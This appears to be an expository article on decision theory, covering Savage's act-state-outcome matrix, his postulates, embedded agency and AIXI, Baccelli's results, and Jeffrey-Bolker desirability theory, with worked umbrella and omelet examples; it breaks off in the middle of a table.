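# Cartesian frames as a generalisation of Savage's act–state–outcome decision matrix

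## What is a decision matrix, and why does it fit badly when the agent is part of the world?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. It usually starts with a decision matrix, a table with a row for each act available to the agent, a column for each possible state of its surroundings, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The statistician Leonard Savage built the best-known theory of such tables in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if by weighting utilities with probabilities. In a later theory, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, acts, states and outcomes are all the same kind of thing.

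A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) call it "a generalized decision matrix" in *Cartesian Frames*. It was developed partly because of dissatisfaction with models that place the agent outside the world it acts on.

### The umbrella matrix

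Someone leaving for a long walk is deciding whether to take an umbrella (u) or not (n), and there will be rain (r) or sun (s).

| | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella (u)** | ur | us |
| **none (n)** | nr | ns |

The rows are acts and the columns are states, meaning circumstances the walker does not control. Each entry is a possible world, which is one complete way things could go at a chosen level of detail. Here, ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, whatever the umbrella's colour.

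A proposition can be defined as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It rains" is the set {ur, nr}, "she has an umbrella" is {ur, us}, and "she gets wet" is {nr}. Logical operations then become operations on sets. "It rains and she has an umbrella" is the intersection of the first two sets, {ur}, and "it does not rain" is the set of all worlds outside {ur, nr}. Four worlds give sixteen propositions, including the empty set, which is true in no world, and the full set, which is true in every world.

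On this reading, acts and states are propositions too. The two acts split the four worlds into {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, and the two states split them into {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. The sets alone don't show that the first split depends on the walker and the second on the weather. Whoever draws the table adds that information by putting one split in the rows and the other in the columns.

### Expected utility and dominance

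To get advice out of the table, decision theorists add two kinds of number. A probability for each state measures how confident the agent is that it obtains, and a utility for each outcome measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, with each one weighted by the probability of its column. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her in either weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with her hands free is worth 10. So:

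EU(umbrella) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(none) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

She should take the umbrella. If the probability of rain were below one half, she should leave it at home.

The utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. If the same three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, their order would be unchanged, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the advice would reverse.

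An agent doesn't need probabilities if one act dominates the others, meaning it leads to a better outcome in every state. Neither of the walker's acts dominates on the original figures, since the umbrella is better in rain and worse in sun. But if she liked carrying it, so that the outcome us were worth 11, taking it would be better in both states (5 against 0, and 11 against 10) and she could ignore the forecast. This reasoning depends on a condition that is easy to miss.

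### The student who does not study

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She takes "pass" and "fail" as her states and draws up a table, to which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attaches these utilities:

| | pass | fail |
|---|---|---|
| **study** | 1 | −8 |
| **do not study** | 5 | −2 |

If the states are passing and failing, not studying dominates studying, because the student would rather avoid the effort whether they pass or fail. By this argument, no student should ever study.

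The student's mistake is to ignore that studying changes which column she is likely to end up in. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so studying is better even though it is dominated. If her chance of passing were a fixed number p whatever she did, not studying would be better by 4p + 6(1 − p), which is positive for every p, and dominance reasoning would be sound.

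She can repair the table by choosing different columns. Let the states be "I would pass either way", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail either way", with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. (This leaves out the odd case of a student who would pass only by not studying.) Studying no longer affects which column she is in. The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6, but not studying no longer dominates, because in the middle column studying gives 1 and not studying gives −2. However, she needs a view about how studying affects exam results before she can write down these columns.

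### Three senses of independence

The usual way to state the condition is that the states must be independent of the acts. "Independent" can mean at least three things, and theories of choice differ over which they require.

Combinatorial independence, which philosophers also call logical independence, is the weakest requirement in everyday cases. It requires every act to be compatible with every state, so that no cell describes an impossibility. The umbrella matrix has this property, and so does the student's first table, since some people study and still fail. A table for the walker with the column "caught in the rain without an umbrella" would lack it, because that state cannot occur in the row "umbrella".

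States are causally independent of acts if the choice of act does not influence which state obtains. Carrying an umbrella does not cause rain, but studying does help the student pass, so the student's first table fails.

Probabilistic independence concerns evidence. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performs the act would not change the probability of the state, that is, if P(state | act) = P(state), where the bar means "given". If every act and every state has positive probability, probabilistic independence implies combinatorial independence, because the probability of each combination is the product of two positive numbers. Combinatorial independence does not imply probabilistic independence, as the student's case shows.

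Evidence and causation usually go together, but one event can be evidence for another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not affect the second. A choice can also be evidence for something it does not cause. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. For a suspect who cares only about her own sentence, confessing dominates, because she serves five years rather than eight if her partner confesses, and none rather than one if he does not. Her choice cannot affect his. Now suppose that he thinks much as she does, and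 that she is 80 per cent confident he will choose whatever she chooses. Weighted by those conditional probabilities, her expected sentence is four years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent.

Causal decision theorists tell her to confess, because they require only that the states be causally independent of her choice. Evidential decision theorists think the probabilities must also reflect what her choice would indicate about the states, so they tell her to keep quiet. This dispute, for which Newcomb's problem is the stock example, has gone on for more than fifty years. People disagree about what "outside the agent's control" means, and so they would draw the matrix's columns differently.

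### Agents inside the world

The example of the partner who thinks alike seems less contrived once we consider that an agent is a physical thing among other physical things. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts on it only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can look for the presses that score best. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, however, is part of the environment she is trying to improve, and which action she takes is, in the paper's words, "just another fact about the environment".

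An embedded agent, like Emmy, is part of the world it chooses in. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Every human fits this description. The agent's body, the reasoning behind its choice, and others' predictions of that choice are all part of the same world as the weather.

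An agent that is part of the world may know itself well enough to know what it is going to do. Suppose it is certain that it will take a ten-dollar bill over a five-dollar one, and asks what would happen if it took the five. The probability of any result B given an act A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). For an act the agent is sure it will not perform, this is 0/0, so the matrix row for taking the five has no value.

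The columns are harder still. Suppose the walker has a companion who knows the walker's habits and packs a spare umbrella on days when she expects the walker to come without one. Once the walker is at the door, nothing she does can change whether the spare was packed, so it looks like a state. But the packing depends on how the walker tends to decide, so her choice is evidence about it. Whether "spare umbrella packed" may head a column therefore depends on whether independence means that the walker's act cannot affect the state or that it gives no evidence about the state, and the probability assigned to it must reflect how well the companion judges character.

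The matrix fits even worse when an agent has copies. Demski and Garrabrant consider two agents with the same program and the same experiences, and point out that whether one of them controls both actions or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". The other copy's action is part of the act if the boundary includes both copies, and part of the state if it includes only one. In the second case, if the program is deterministic and the inputs are identical, the cells in which the copies act differently describe no possible world. Even combinatorial independence then fails, because some acts cannot be combined with some states.

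Facts about the agent can enter the columns even without copies or predictors. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use the ages to which she might live as her states, though they are the natural choice, because smoking affects them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a Savage-style table would need states that describe her physiological propensity to react to smoking. This repair is respectable, much like the student's, but it makes the state a fact about her own body, and she would struggle to list the possible states without knowing a good deal of medicine.

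An agent that is smaller than its world cannot make a list of states that leaves nothing out, because it cannot hold a complete description of the world, least of all one that includes a complete description of itself. A second problem would remain even with more memory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and lay the road so as to prove it wrong. No map is accurate, because the map helps determine the route. An agent's list of states has a similar problem when others can read the agent.

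AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program could approximate from below. This class covers practically anything one would normally want to model, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the class, so theorems that assume the true environment is in the class no longer apply. Nobody will ever run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that its uncomputability only illustrates the difficulty, which is that the model defines rational choice for an agent much bigger than its environment, and an embedded agent is never that. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation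 of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. The same paper studies a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, with some positive and some negative results.

It is still easy to write down a decision problem for somebody else, as the umbrella matrix did in a few lines. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that such problems look easy because their author stands outside them and has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a gap where the agent fits, which they reckon is "most of the work". The walker at her door is inside the problem. She can look out of the window to see whether it is raining, but she cannot observe what the world would be like under each choice she could make.

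## What does Savage assume about acts, states and consequences?

The umbrella matrix included the walker's probabilities and utilities. Savage instead assumes only that a person can rank acts. He proves that if the ranking satisfies certain conditions, it determines a probability for every set of states and a utility for every consequence. The proof requires the ranking to include many acts that nobody could perform, and much of the criticism of the theory is about these acts.

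### Acts as functions

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. "The world" is whatever the person is concerned with, and it can be as small as one egg, which is either good or rotten. A world of a dozen eggs has 2¹² = 4,096 states. An event is a set of states, such as the twelve in which exactly one egg is rotten. A consequence is "anything that may happen to the person".

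In Savage's own example, someone finishing an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten.

| | sixth egg good | sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **break into bowl** | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| **break into saucer** | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| **throw away** | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

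Savage identifies each act with its row in the matrix, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one. For example, breaking the egg into the bowl is the row that gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. An act is therefore a function from the set of states, S, to the set of consequences, X.

This format can accommodate further uncertainty and later decisions. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage doubles the number of states so that each also specifies whether it would. If a ruined omelet would force a further decision about breakfast, he replaces "break into bowl" with several plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is ruined. Taken to the limit, this would mean choosing a single policy for the rest of one's life. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", so in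 practice he applies the theory to small worlds.

In the standard statement of the theory, the acts are all the functions from S to X, whether or not anyone could carry them out. The omelet table has six different consequences and two states, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions, of which the cook can perform three.

The walker's case is smaller. Suppose she cares about only three consequences: being dry but burdened with an umbrella, being dry and free, and being wet. With two states, there are nine functions from states to consequences. The table below gives the expected utility of each function, using the umbrella matrix's utilities of 5, 10 and 0 and its probability of 0.6 for rain. The row shows the consequence if it rains, and the column shows the consequence if the sun shines.

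| | sun: dry but burdened | sun: dry and free | sun: wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rain: dry but burdened** | 5 (carry) | 7 | 3 |
| **rain: dry and free** | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| **rain: wet** | 2 | 4 (leave) | 0 |

Only "carry" and "leave" are real options. Carrying the umbrella is a constant act, meaning it has the same consequence in every state. If she knew the weather before choosing, two more functions would become possible: taking the umbrella only in rain (worth 7) and taking it only in sun (worth 2).

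Savage's theory requires her to rank all nine acts, including the other five, which she couldn't perform even with a forecast. The constant act "dry and free", worth 10, would have her walk through the rain carrying nothing and stay dry. The act worth 6 would keep her dry and free in the rain but soak her in sunshine.

### The seven postulates

P1 requires the person's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. Of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and if f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. Savage admits that he could not refute someone who simply preferred to break this rule. But when he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, he says he feels as uncomfortable as when he finds a contradiction in his beliefs, and he never has trouble reversing one of the three preferences. He thinks the postulates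 describe people's behaviour only crudely, and he wants them mainly to check that his own decisions are consistent.

P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

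The exact version uses spliced acts. If f and g are acts and T is an event, the act "f on T, g elsewhere" has the consequences of f in every state in T and those of g in every other state. P2 is then the following condition.

*For all acts f, g, h and k and every event T: if (f on T, h elsewhere) is at least as good as (g on T, h elsewhere), then (f on T, k elsewhere) is at least as good as (g on T, k elsewhere).*

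In other words, if two acts agree outside T, the preference between them doesn't depend on what they agree on. The walker's table has this property. Being dry but burdened in the rain beats being wet in the rain by 3, whatever outcome the two acts share in the sun: 5 against 2, 7 against 4, and 3 against 0.

P2 gives "f is at least as good as g given T" a definite meaning. It means that f is at least as good as g once both are altered to agree outside T, and the choice of alteration does not matter. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, proves in a few lines that the businessman's reasoning follows. Here f is buying, g is not buying, and T is a Republican victory.

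1. Buying is at least as good given T, so (f on T, g elsewhere) is at least as good as g.
2. Buying is at least as good given that T is false, so (g on T, f elsewhere) is at least as good as g.
3. The two acts in step 2 agree on T, where both have the consequences of g. By P2 he can put the consequences of f there instead, so f is at least as good as (f on T, g elsewhere).
4. By steps 3 and 1 and the transitivity in P1, f is at least as good as g.

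P3 requires a person's preferences among consequences to be the same in every event, except null events, which the person treats as virtually impossible. Savage needs constant acts to state P3, because he counts one consequence as better than another if the person prefers the act that always yields the first to the act that always yields the second.

Savage's test case is someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. This would violate P3 if owning a racket were a consequence, but Savage says it is not. Buying the racket is an act, and the consequences are things like "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

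P4 separates beliefs from prizes. If someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the prize should not change that preference. The walker would rather be dry and free in rain and wet in sun (6) than wet in rain and dry and free in sun (4), so she must think rain more likely than sun. If the prize is only to be dry but burdened, her preference is the same (3 against 2). P5 adds that she is not indifferent among all consequences, since otherwise none could serve as a prize.

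Suppose the person prefers f to g, and take any consequence x, however good or bad. P6 requires that she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that she would still prefer f to g if x replaced either act's consequences on that event. Savage has in mind a coin tossed many times. Any particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that attaching even a dreadful consequence to it alone would not change her preference.

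No finite table can satisfy P6. The walker prefers carrying the umbrella (5) to leaving it (4), and she can divide the states only into rain and sun. If carrying the umbrella left her wet in the rain, that act would be worth only 2, and her preference would reverse. The umbrella and omelet tables therefore illustrate the structure of Savage's theory without meeting its conditions.

This is less of a limitation than it sounds, because one can split each state by adding coin tosses or other details. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) shows that a finite model satisfying P1 to P5 can be extended in this way to a countably infinite model that also satisfies P6, provided some probability function fits the finite model's ranking of events by likelihood.

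P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Under P7, if f is at least as good, given T, as each consequence that g might yield in T, then f is at least as good as g given T. The same holds with "at least as bad" in place of "at least as good".

### The representation theorem

If a person's ranking satisfies all seven postulates, there is a probability function P on events and a utility function u on consequences such that she ranks f at least as high as g exactly when f has at least as much expected utility. For an act with finitely many consequences,

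EU(f) = Σₓ P(f yields x) × u(x),

where the sum runs over the consequences x. For other acts an integral replaces the sum. According to the theorem, P is the only probability function that will do, and u is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Any other suitable utility function has the form au + b, with a greater than 0.

Savage's proof derives the probabilities first. Preferences between bets rank events from less to more likely. P6 then lets Savage divide the set of states into as many nearly equally likely pieces as he wants, and he can approximate any event's probability as closely as he likes by comparing the event with unions of these pieces.

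Utilities come from comparisons with gambles. On a scale where "wet" is 0 and "dry and free" is 10, being dry but burdened is worth 5 if the walker is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of leaving her wet or dry and free.

The walker's real options are not enough to determine these numbers. If "wet" is worth 0, "dry and free" is worth 1, "dry but burdened" is worth some unknown b, and her probability of rain is p, then carrying the umbrella is worth b and leaving it is worth 1 − p. Her choice to carry it shows only that b is greater than 1 − p. She might carry it because she is nearly sure of rain or because she hardly minds carrying an umbrella. To tell these apart, Savage needs her to rank acts that she cannot perform.

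### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, a requirement the philosopher John Broome called the "rectangular field assumption". Bolker, whose own theory does not make this assumption, thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they believe cannot happen.

Constant acts are the most familiar case. Gaifman and Liu point out in *Context-dependent Utilities* that the theory requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. If it is rotten, the act must produce that omelet from only five good eggs. Savage never lists the existence of such acts among his postulates, but his derivation of utilities depends on it.

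Savage's treatment of the picnic makes this problem worse. To satisfy P3, he has to describe consequences in enough detail that their value no longer depends on the state. But the more detailed a consequence is, the fewer states it can occur in. The picnicker can own a racket wherever the picnic is held, but she can't have "a refreshing swim with friends" everywhere. The constant act for that consequence has her enjoying a swim even in the state where she sits on a dry beach holding a racket. Describing consequences more vaguely would avoid this impossible combination, but their value would then depend on the state again, which P3 doesn't allow.

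A defender may answer that these acts are only thought experiments, and that ranking them might still show what someone believes and wants. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine the miraculous omelet, but they object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his everyday options.

They add that people normally reason in the opposite direction from the theorem. The cook considers how likely the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, and forms a preference from that. The walker would presumably do the same if someone asked her to rank being dry and free if it rains and wet if it is sunny. If so, her answer would come from her probabilities and utilities and could hardly be independent evidence for them, although it could still show whether they were consistent.

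Another solution is to replace each consequence with a sum of money of equal value, since money can be paid in any state. If a six-egg omelet is worth k dollars to the cook, the constant act pays him k dollars. Gaifman and Liu doubt that this equivalence means much to somebody whose task is to finish an omelet. They also think that using money loses the main attraction of Savage's theory, its ability to evaluate consequences other than winning or losing money.

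Their own solution keeps P1 to P6 but assumes only two constant acts, a worse one, c₀, with utility 0 and a better one, c₁, with utility 1. Bets with these two prizes are enough to derive all the probabilities. If some available act yields a consequence x on an event A with positive probability, the utility of x can be found from the spliced act "x on A, c₀ elsewhere". When this act is neither worse than c₀ nor better than c₁, the agent is indifferent between it and "c₁ on E, c₀ elsewhere" for some event E, and the utility of x is P(E)/P(A). Similar comparisons cover spliced acts that are better than c₁ or worse than c₀.

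Suppose, for instance, that the walker can also stay at home, which would be the same for her in any weather, and that she likes this less than carrying an umbrella. Staying at home is then c₀ and carrying an umbrella is c₁. "Dry and free" is possible only in the sun, which has a probability of 0.4. If she finds a plan to walk without an umbrella in the sun and stay at home in the rain as good as getting c₁ with probability 0.8 and c₀ otherwise, then being dry and free has a utility of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and she never has to imagine being dry and free in the rain.

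Gaifman and Liu give up some generality in exchange. Their theorem covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, and it assigns utilities only to consequences that some act yields with positive probability. They consider this enough for any decision a person will face. Savage wanted to cover infinite cases too, because infinite sets often simplify the mathematics.

The new derivation still needs two constant acts, free splicing and infinitely many events, so it removes the miraculous omelets but does not limit the agent to acts she can actually perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a 2007 result by Richard Bradley instead drops the rectangular field assumption by adding structure to the set of things the agent ranks.

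### Other probabilities for the same choices

Even preferences over every act Savage requires may not determine what the agent believes, because his uniqueness result holds only among representations that use the same utility function in every state. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) examines what happens without this restriction.

Suppose that an observer thinks the walker's probability of rain is 0.5, when Savage's method gives 0.6. The observer can still account for all her choices by multiplying the utility of everything that happens to her in rain by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and of everything that happens in sun by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Then:

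EU(carry) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4

These values and those of the other seven acts are the same as before. On this account, she thinks rain and sun are equally likely but cares more about what happens to her when it rains.

The same method works for any finite number of states. If p is the probability function from Savage's theorem and q is any other that gives every state a positive probability, each state s can be given its own utility function, vₛ(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x). Then q(s) × vₛ(x) equals p(s) × u(x), so no choice between acts can distinguish p and u from q and the functions vₛ. P3 does not exclude this, because it concerns only the order of consequences within each state, and multiplying by a positive number preserves that order.

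Baccelli concludes that one could attribute the same probabilities to all of Savage's decision-makers, however differently they behave. Choices do not even determine which states an agent considers impossible. If what would happen in some state never affects her choices, she may either give that state zero probability or consider all outcomes in it equally good.

Baccelli notes that this kind of variation affects utilities less. Within each state that matters to the agent's choices, the consequences keep the same order, and the differences between their utilities do too.

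One response is to insist on a single utility function for all states. Savage's advice about the picnic suggests this, since a full enough description of each consequence should include everything the person cares about. But her choices cannot confirm that the description is full enough, and Baccelli argues that stricter versions of the postulates would not help. She might instead know by introspection how likely she thinks rain is. That would be enough for someone who wants advice on what to do, but Savage wanted to base probabilities on decisions because he distrusted introspective answers.

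Baccelli also considers probabilities and utilities that vary with the act. Suppose that there are three states and that an act f pays 49, 25 and 1 in them, while g pays 2, 2 and 32. With probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and with utility equal to the amount paid, f is as good as a certain 25 and g as good as a certain 8. One gets the same two amounts by evaluating f with probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and the square root of the payment as its utility, and g with probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and the logarithm to base 2. For f, the second calculation gives

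(12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5,

and 5 is the square root of 25.

The new probabilities for f make its better payments more likely. Baccelli suggests they could describe someone who believes effort will improve the odds, while the different utility function reflects the burden of that effort. In some cases these two changes cancel out exactly, and the person's choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates even though she believes she can influence which state obtains.

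Savage's theory gives each state one probability, whichever act the person chooses, but Baccelli's result shows that someone can obey the postulates without regarding the states as independent of her acts. Since the preferences alone do not guarantee this independence, whoever draws up the table has to ensure it separately. The student did not do this when she left out the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

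### No probabilities for one's own acts

Savage assigns probabilities only to events, which are sets of states. Only four of the sixteen propositions about the umbrella matrix's four possible worlds are events: "it rains", "it is sunny", the proposition that is always true and the one that is never true. "She takes the umbrella" is not an event, because she might take it in either weather. "She gets wet" is not an event either, because rain leaves her wet or dry depending on what she does. The theory gives a probability of 0.6 that she gets wet if she leaves the umbrella at home and 0 if she takes it, but it gives no unconditional probability that she gets wet.

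Adding columns would not solve the problem. If each state also specified whether she takes the umbrella, each would be compatible with only one of her acts, and there would be no state in which to compare the two. More generally, if some state leaves open whether she performs an act, no set of states can be equivalent to the proposition that she performs it.

Some philosophers welcome this gap. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent has no probabilities for acts she is free to choose, since they would play no part in her decision. The argument extends to outcomes that depend on the act. Suppose the walker puts her chance of getting wet at 0.12. If her probabilities are coherent, this must equal 0.6 times her probability of leaving the umbrella, which must therefore be 0.2. On Spohn's view she cannot have that probability, so she cannot have one for getting wet either.

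That is hard to believe. People have opinions about whether they will eat dinner tomorrow, although it is largely up to them. A person can also have an attitude that plays no part in a decision. The walker may like rain for its own sake, even though this is irrelevant to whether she should take an umbrella, because she cannot change the weather.

A more modest defence is that Savage's probabilities describe only some of the walker's beliefs. This is a reasonable way to read the theorem, but it leaves open whether her beliefs about herself are consistent with each other or with her beliefs about the weather. The companion with the spare umbrella doesn't have this difficulty, because the walker's choice is part of the state in the companion's own decision problem and so has a probability like any other event.

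## How does Jeffrey–Bolker theory manage without separate acts and states?

Savage's theory gives the walker no overall probability of getting wet. Jeffrey supplied one in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating "she takes the umbrella", "it rains" and "she gets wet" as propositions of the same kind. She assigns each a probability and a degree of desire, and ranks them all in one order. As Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* points out, the ranking includes matters she cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

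### Desirability

Suppose the walker has the following probabilities and utilities for the four possible worlds. She now likes having the umbrella more in rain than in sun.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | probability 0.4, utility 6 | probability 0.1, utility 4 |
| **none** | probability 0.1, utility 0 | probability 0.4, utility 10 |

Her probability of getting wet is 0.1, and her probability of taking the umbrella is 0.5. Her probability of rain is also 0.5, but it is 0.8 given that she takes the umbrella and 0.2 given that she leaves it. Perhaps damp air tends to make her take the umbrella, though she doesn't consciously notice the damp.

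The desirability of a proposition is its conditional expected utility, meaning the utility she expects given that the proposition is true:

des(A) = E(u | A)

For "umbrella" this is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and for "none" it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. "Rain" has a desirability of 4.8 and "sun" 8.8. The proposition that is true in every world has a desirability of 6.8, which is how well she expects things to go.

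Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, writes the same quantity as a quotient. Let value(A) be the sum of probability times utility over the worlds in A (or an integral, if there are infinitely many). Then

des(A) = value(A) / P(A)

The value of "umbrella" is 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8, and dividing by its probability, 0.5, gives its desirability of 5.6 again. Value is a signed measure, which means it adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, but can be negative. The values of "umbrella" and "none" are 2.8 and 4, which add up to 6.8. Desirabilities instead average, with probabilities as weights, so the whole has a desirability of 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.8.

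Dividing the worlds by the weather gives the same answer, 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 8.8 = 6.8, and so would any other division. The philosopher James Joyce calls this property partition invariance and thinks any acceptable theory of choice must have it. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000), he argues that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only when the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, which is seldom true of the tables people draw. Jeffrey's formula can use the exam student's "pass" and "fail" without further detail, because it weights them by their probabilities given each act.

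Desirability measures how welcome a proposition would be as news. Someone who prefers A to B need not prefer not-B to not-A, and Jeffrey lists the inference from the first preference to the second among the fallacies of preference. For example, the walker would rather learn that it will rain (4.8) than that she will carry an umbrella in the sun (4). But she would also rather learn that it will not rain (8.8) than that she will not carry an umbrella in the sun (about 7.1). She already thought she was unlikely to carry an umbrella in the sun, so ruling it out changes her expectations very little.

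### Bolker's theorem

Like Savage, Jeffrey wanted to recover probabilities and desirabilities from preferences alone. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) showed when this is possible.

The propositions must form a Boolean algebra, which contains the negation of each of its propositions and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. The algebra must also be complete, meaning that it contains the conjunction and disjunction of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one. Finally, it must be atomless, meaning that every proposition except the impossible one splits into two stronger propositions that are both possible. As with Savage's P6, we can use coin tosses to split propositions.

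The walker's sixteen propositions form a complete algebra with four atoms, one for each world. No algebra that contains every set of worlds is atomless, because a set containing a single world has no smaller subset except the empty set. An algebra that is both complete and atomless can be built by taking the worlds to be the points on a line segment. Its propositions are the sets of points that have a length. Two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero, so a single point is equivalent to the empty set and counts as impossible.

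The person ranks every proposition except the impossible one. Her ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous (roughly, a small enough change to a proposition never makes it jump in the ranking). It must satisfy two further axioms.

Averaging says that if A and B are incompatible and A is at least as good as B, then "A or B" is no better than A and no worse than B. Jeffrey's formula guarantees this. If w is the probability of A given "A or B", then

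des(A or B) = w × des(A) + (1 − w) × des(B),

which must lie between the two. The walker's 6.8 lies between 5.6 and 8, as it should.

Impartiality is harder to see the point of:

*Let A and B be incompatible and equally desirable. If "A or C" is exactly as desirable as "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and differs from them in desirability, then the same is true for every such C.*

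The axiom gives a test of whether A and B are equally probable. Suppose that two coin tosses divide the world "no umbrella, sun" into a part where both land heads, with probability 0.1, and a part where they don't, with probability 0.3. Both parts have a desirability of 10. She then joins each part to "no umbrella, rain", which has probability 0.1 and desirability 0. The disjunction with the smaller part has a desirability of (0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5, and the one with the larger part has a desirability of (0.3 × 10)/0.4 = 7.5. If a single toss had divided the world equally, the two disjunctions would have been equally desirable, whatever she joined to both halves.

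Impartiality lacks the immediate appeal of averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeffrey's candid defence: "The axiom is there because we need it".

Bolker explains why impartiality is needed. For any number x, take x × P(A) − value(A). For "umbrella" this is 0.5x − 2.8, which is zero exactly when x is 5.6, the proposition's desirability. Averaging and continuity guarantee only that some function of x and A has zeros that reproduce the person's ranking. Adding impartiality guarantees that this function can be built from a single probability measure and a single value measure. The theorem follows: there are a probability function and a desirability function, related by Jeffrey's formula, such that she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when des(A) is at least des(B).

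Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't require the rectangular field assumption. The walker never has to rank being dry and free in the rain, since no possible proposition describes it. She also doesn't have to obey the sure-thing principle, which is unreasonable when acts affect the probabilities of states.

### Looser probabilities

The price is that preferences determine probabilities less tightly than in Savage's theory. Joyce states Bolker's result as follows. Choose the zero of desirability so that the proposition true in every world has desirability 0. Then, for any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(A) positive (and not arbitrarily close to zero) for every A, the functions

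P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A))

des′(A) = des(A) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × des(A))

represent the same preferences as P and des.

For the walker, this means subtracting 6.8 from every desirability. The table then gives the probability of each proposition, with its desirability in brackets, for two choices of c.

| | original | c = 0.1 | c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella, rain** | 0.4 (−0.8) | 0.368 (−0.96) | 0.432 (−0.67) |
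| **umbrella, sun** | 0.1 (−2.8) | 0.072 (−4.28) | 0.128 (−1.97) |
| **none, rain** | 0.1 (−6.8) | 0.032 (−23.38) | 0.168 (−3.64) |
| **none, sun** | 0.4 (3.2) | 0.528 (2.67) | 0.272 (4.24) |
| **rain** | 0.5 (−2) | 0.4 (−2.75) | 0.6 (−1.5) |
| **umbrella** | 0.5 (−1.2) | 0.44 (−1.5) | 0.56 (−0.96) |

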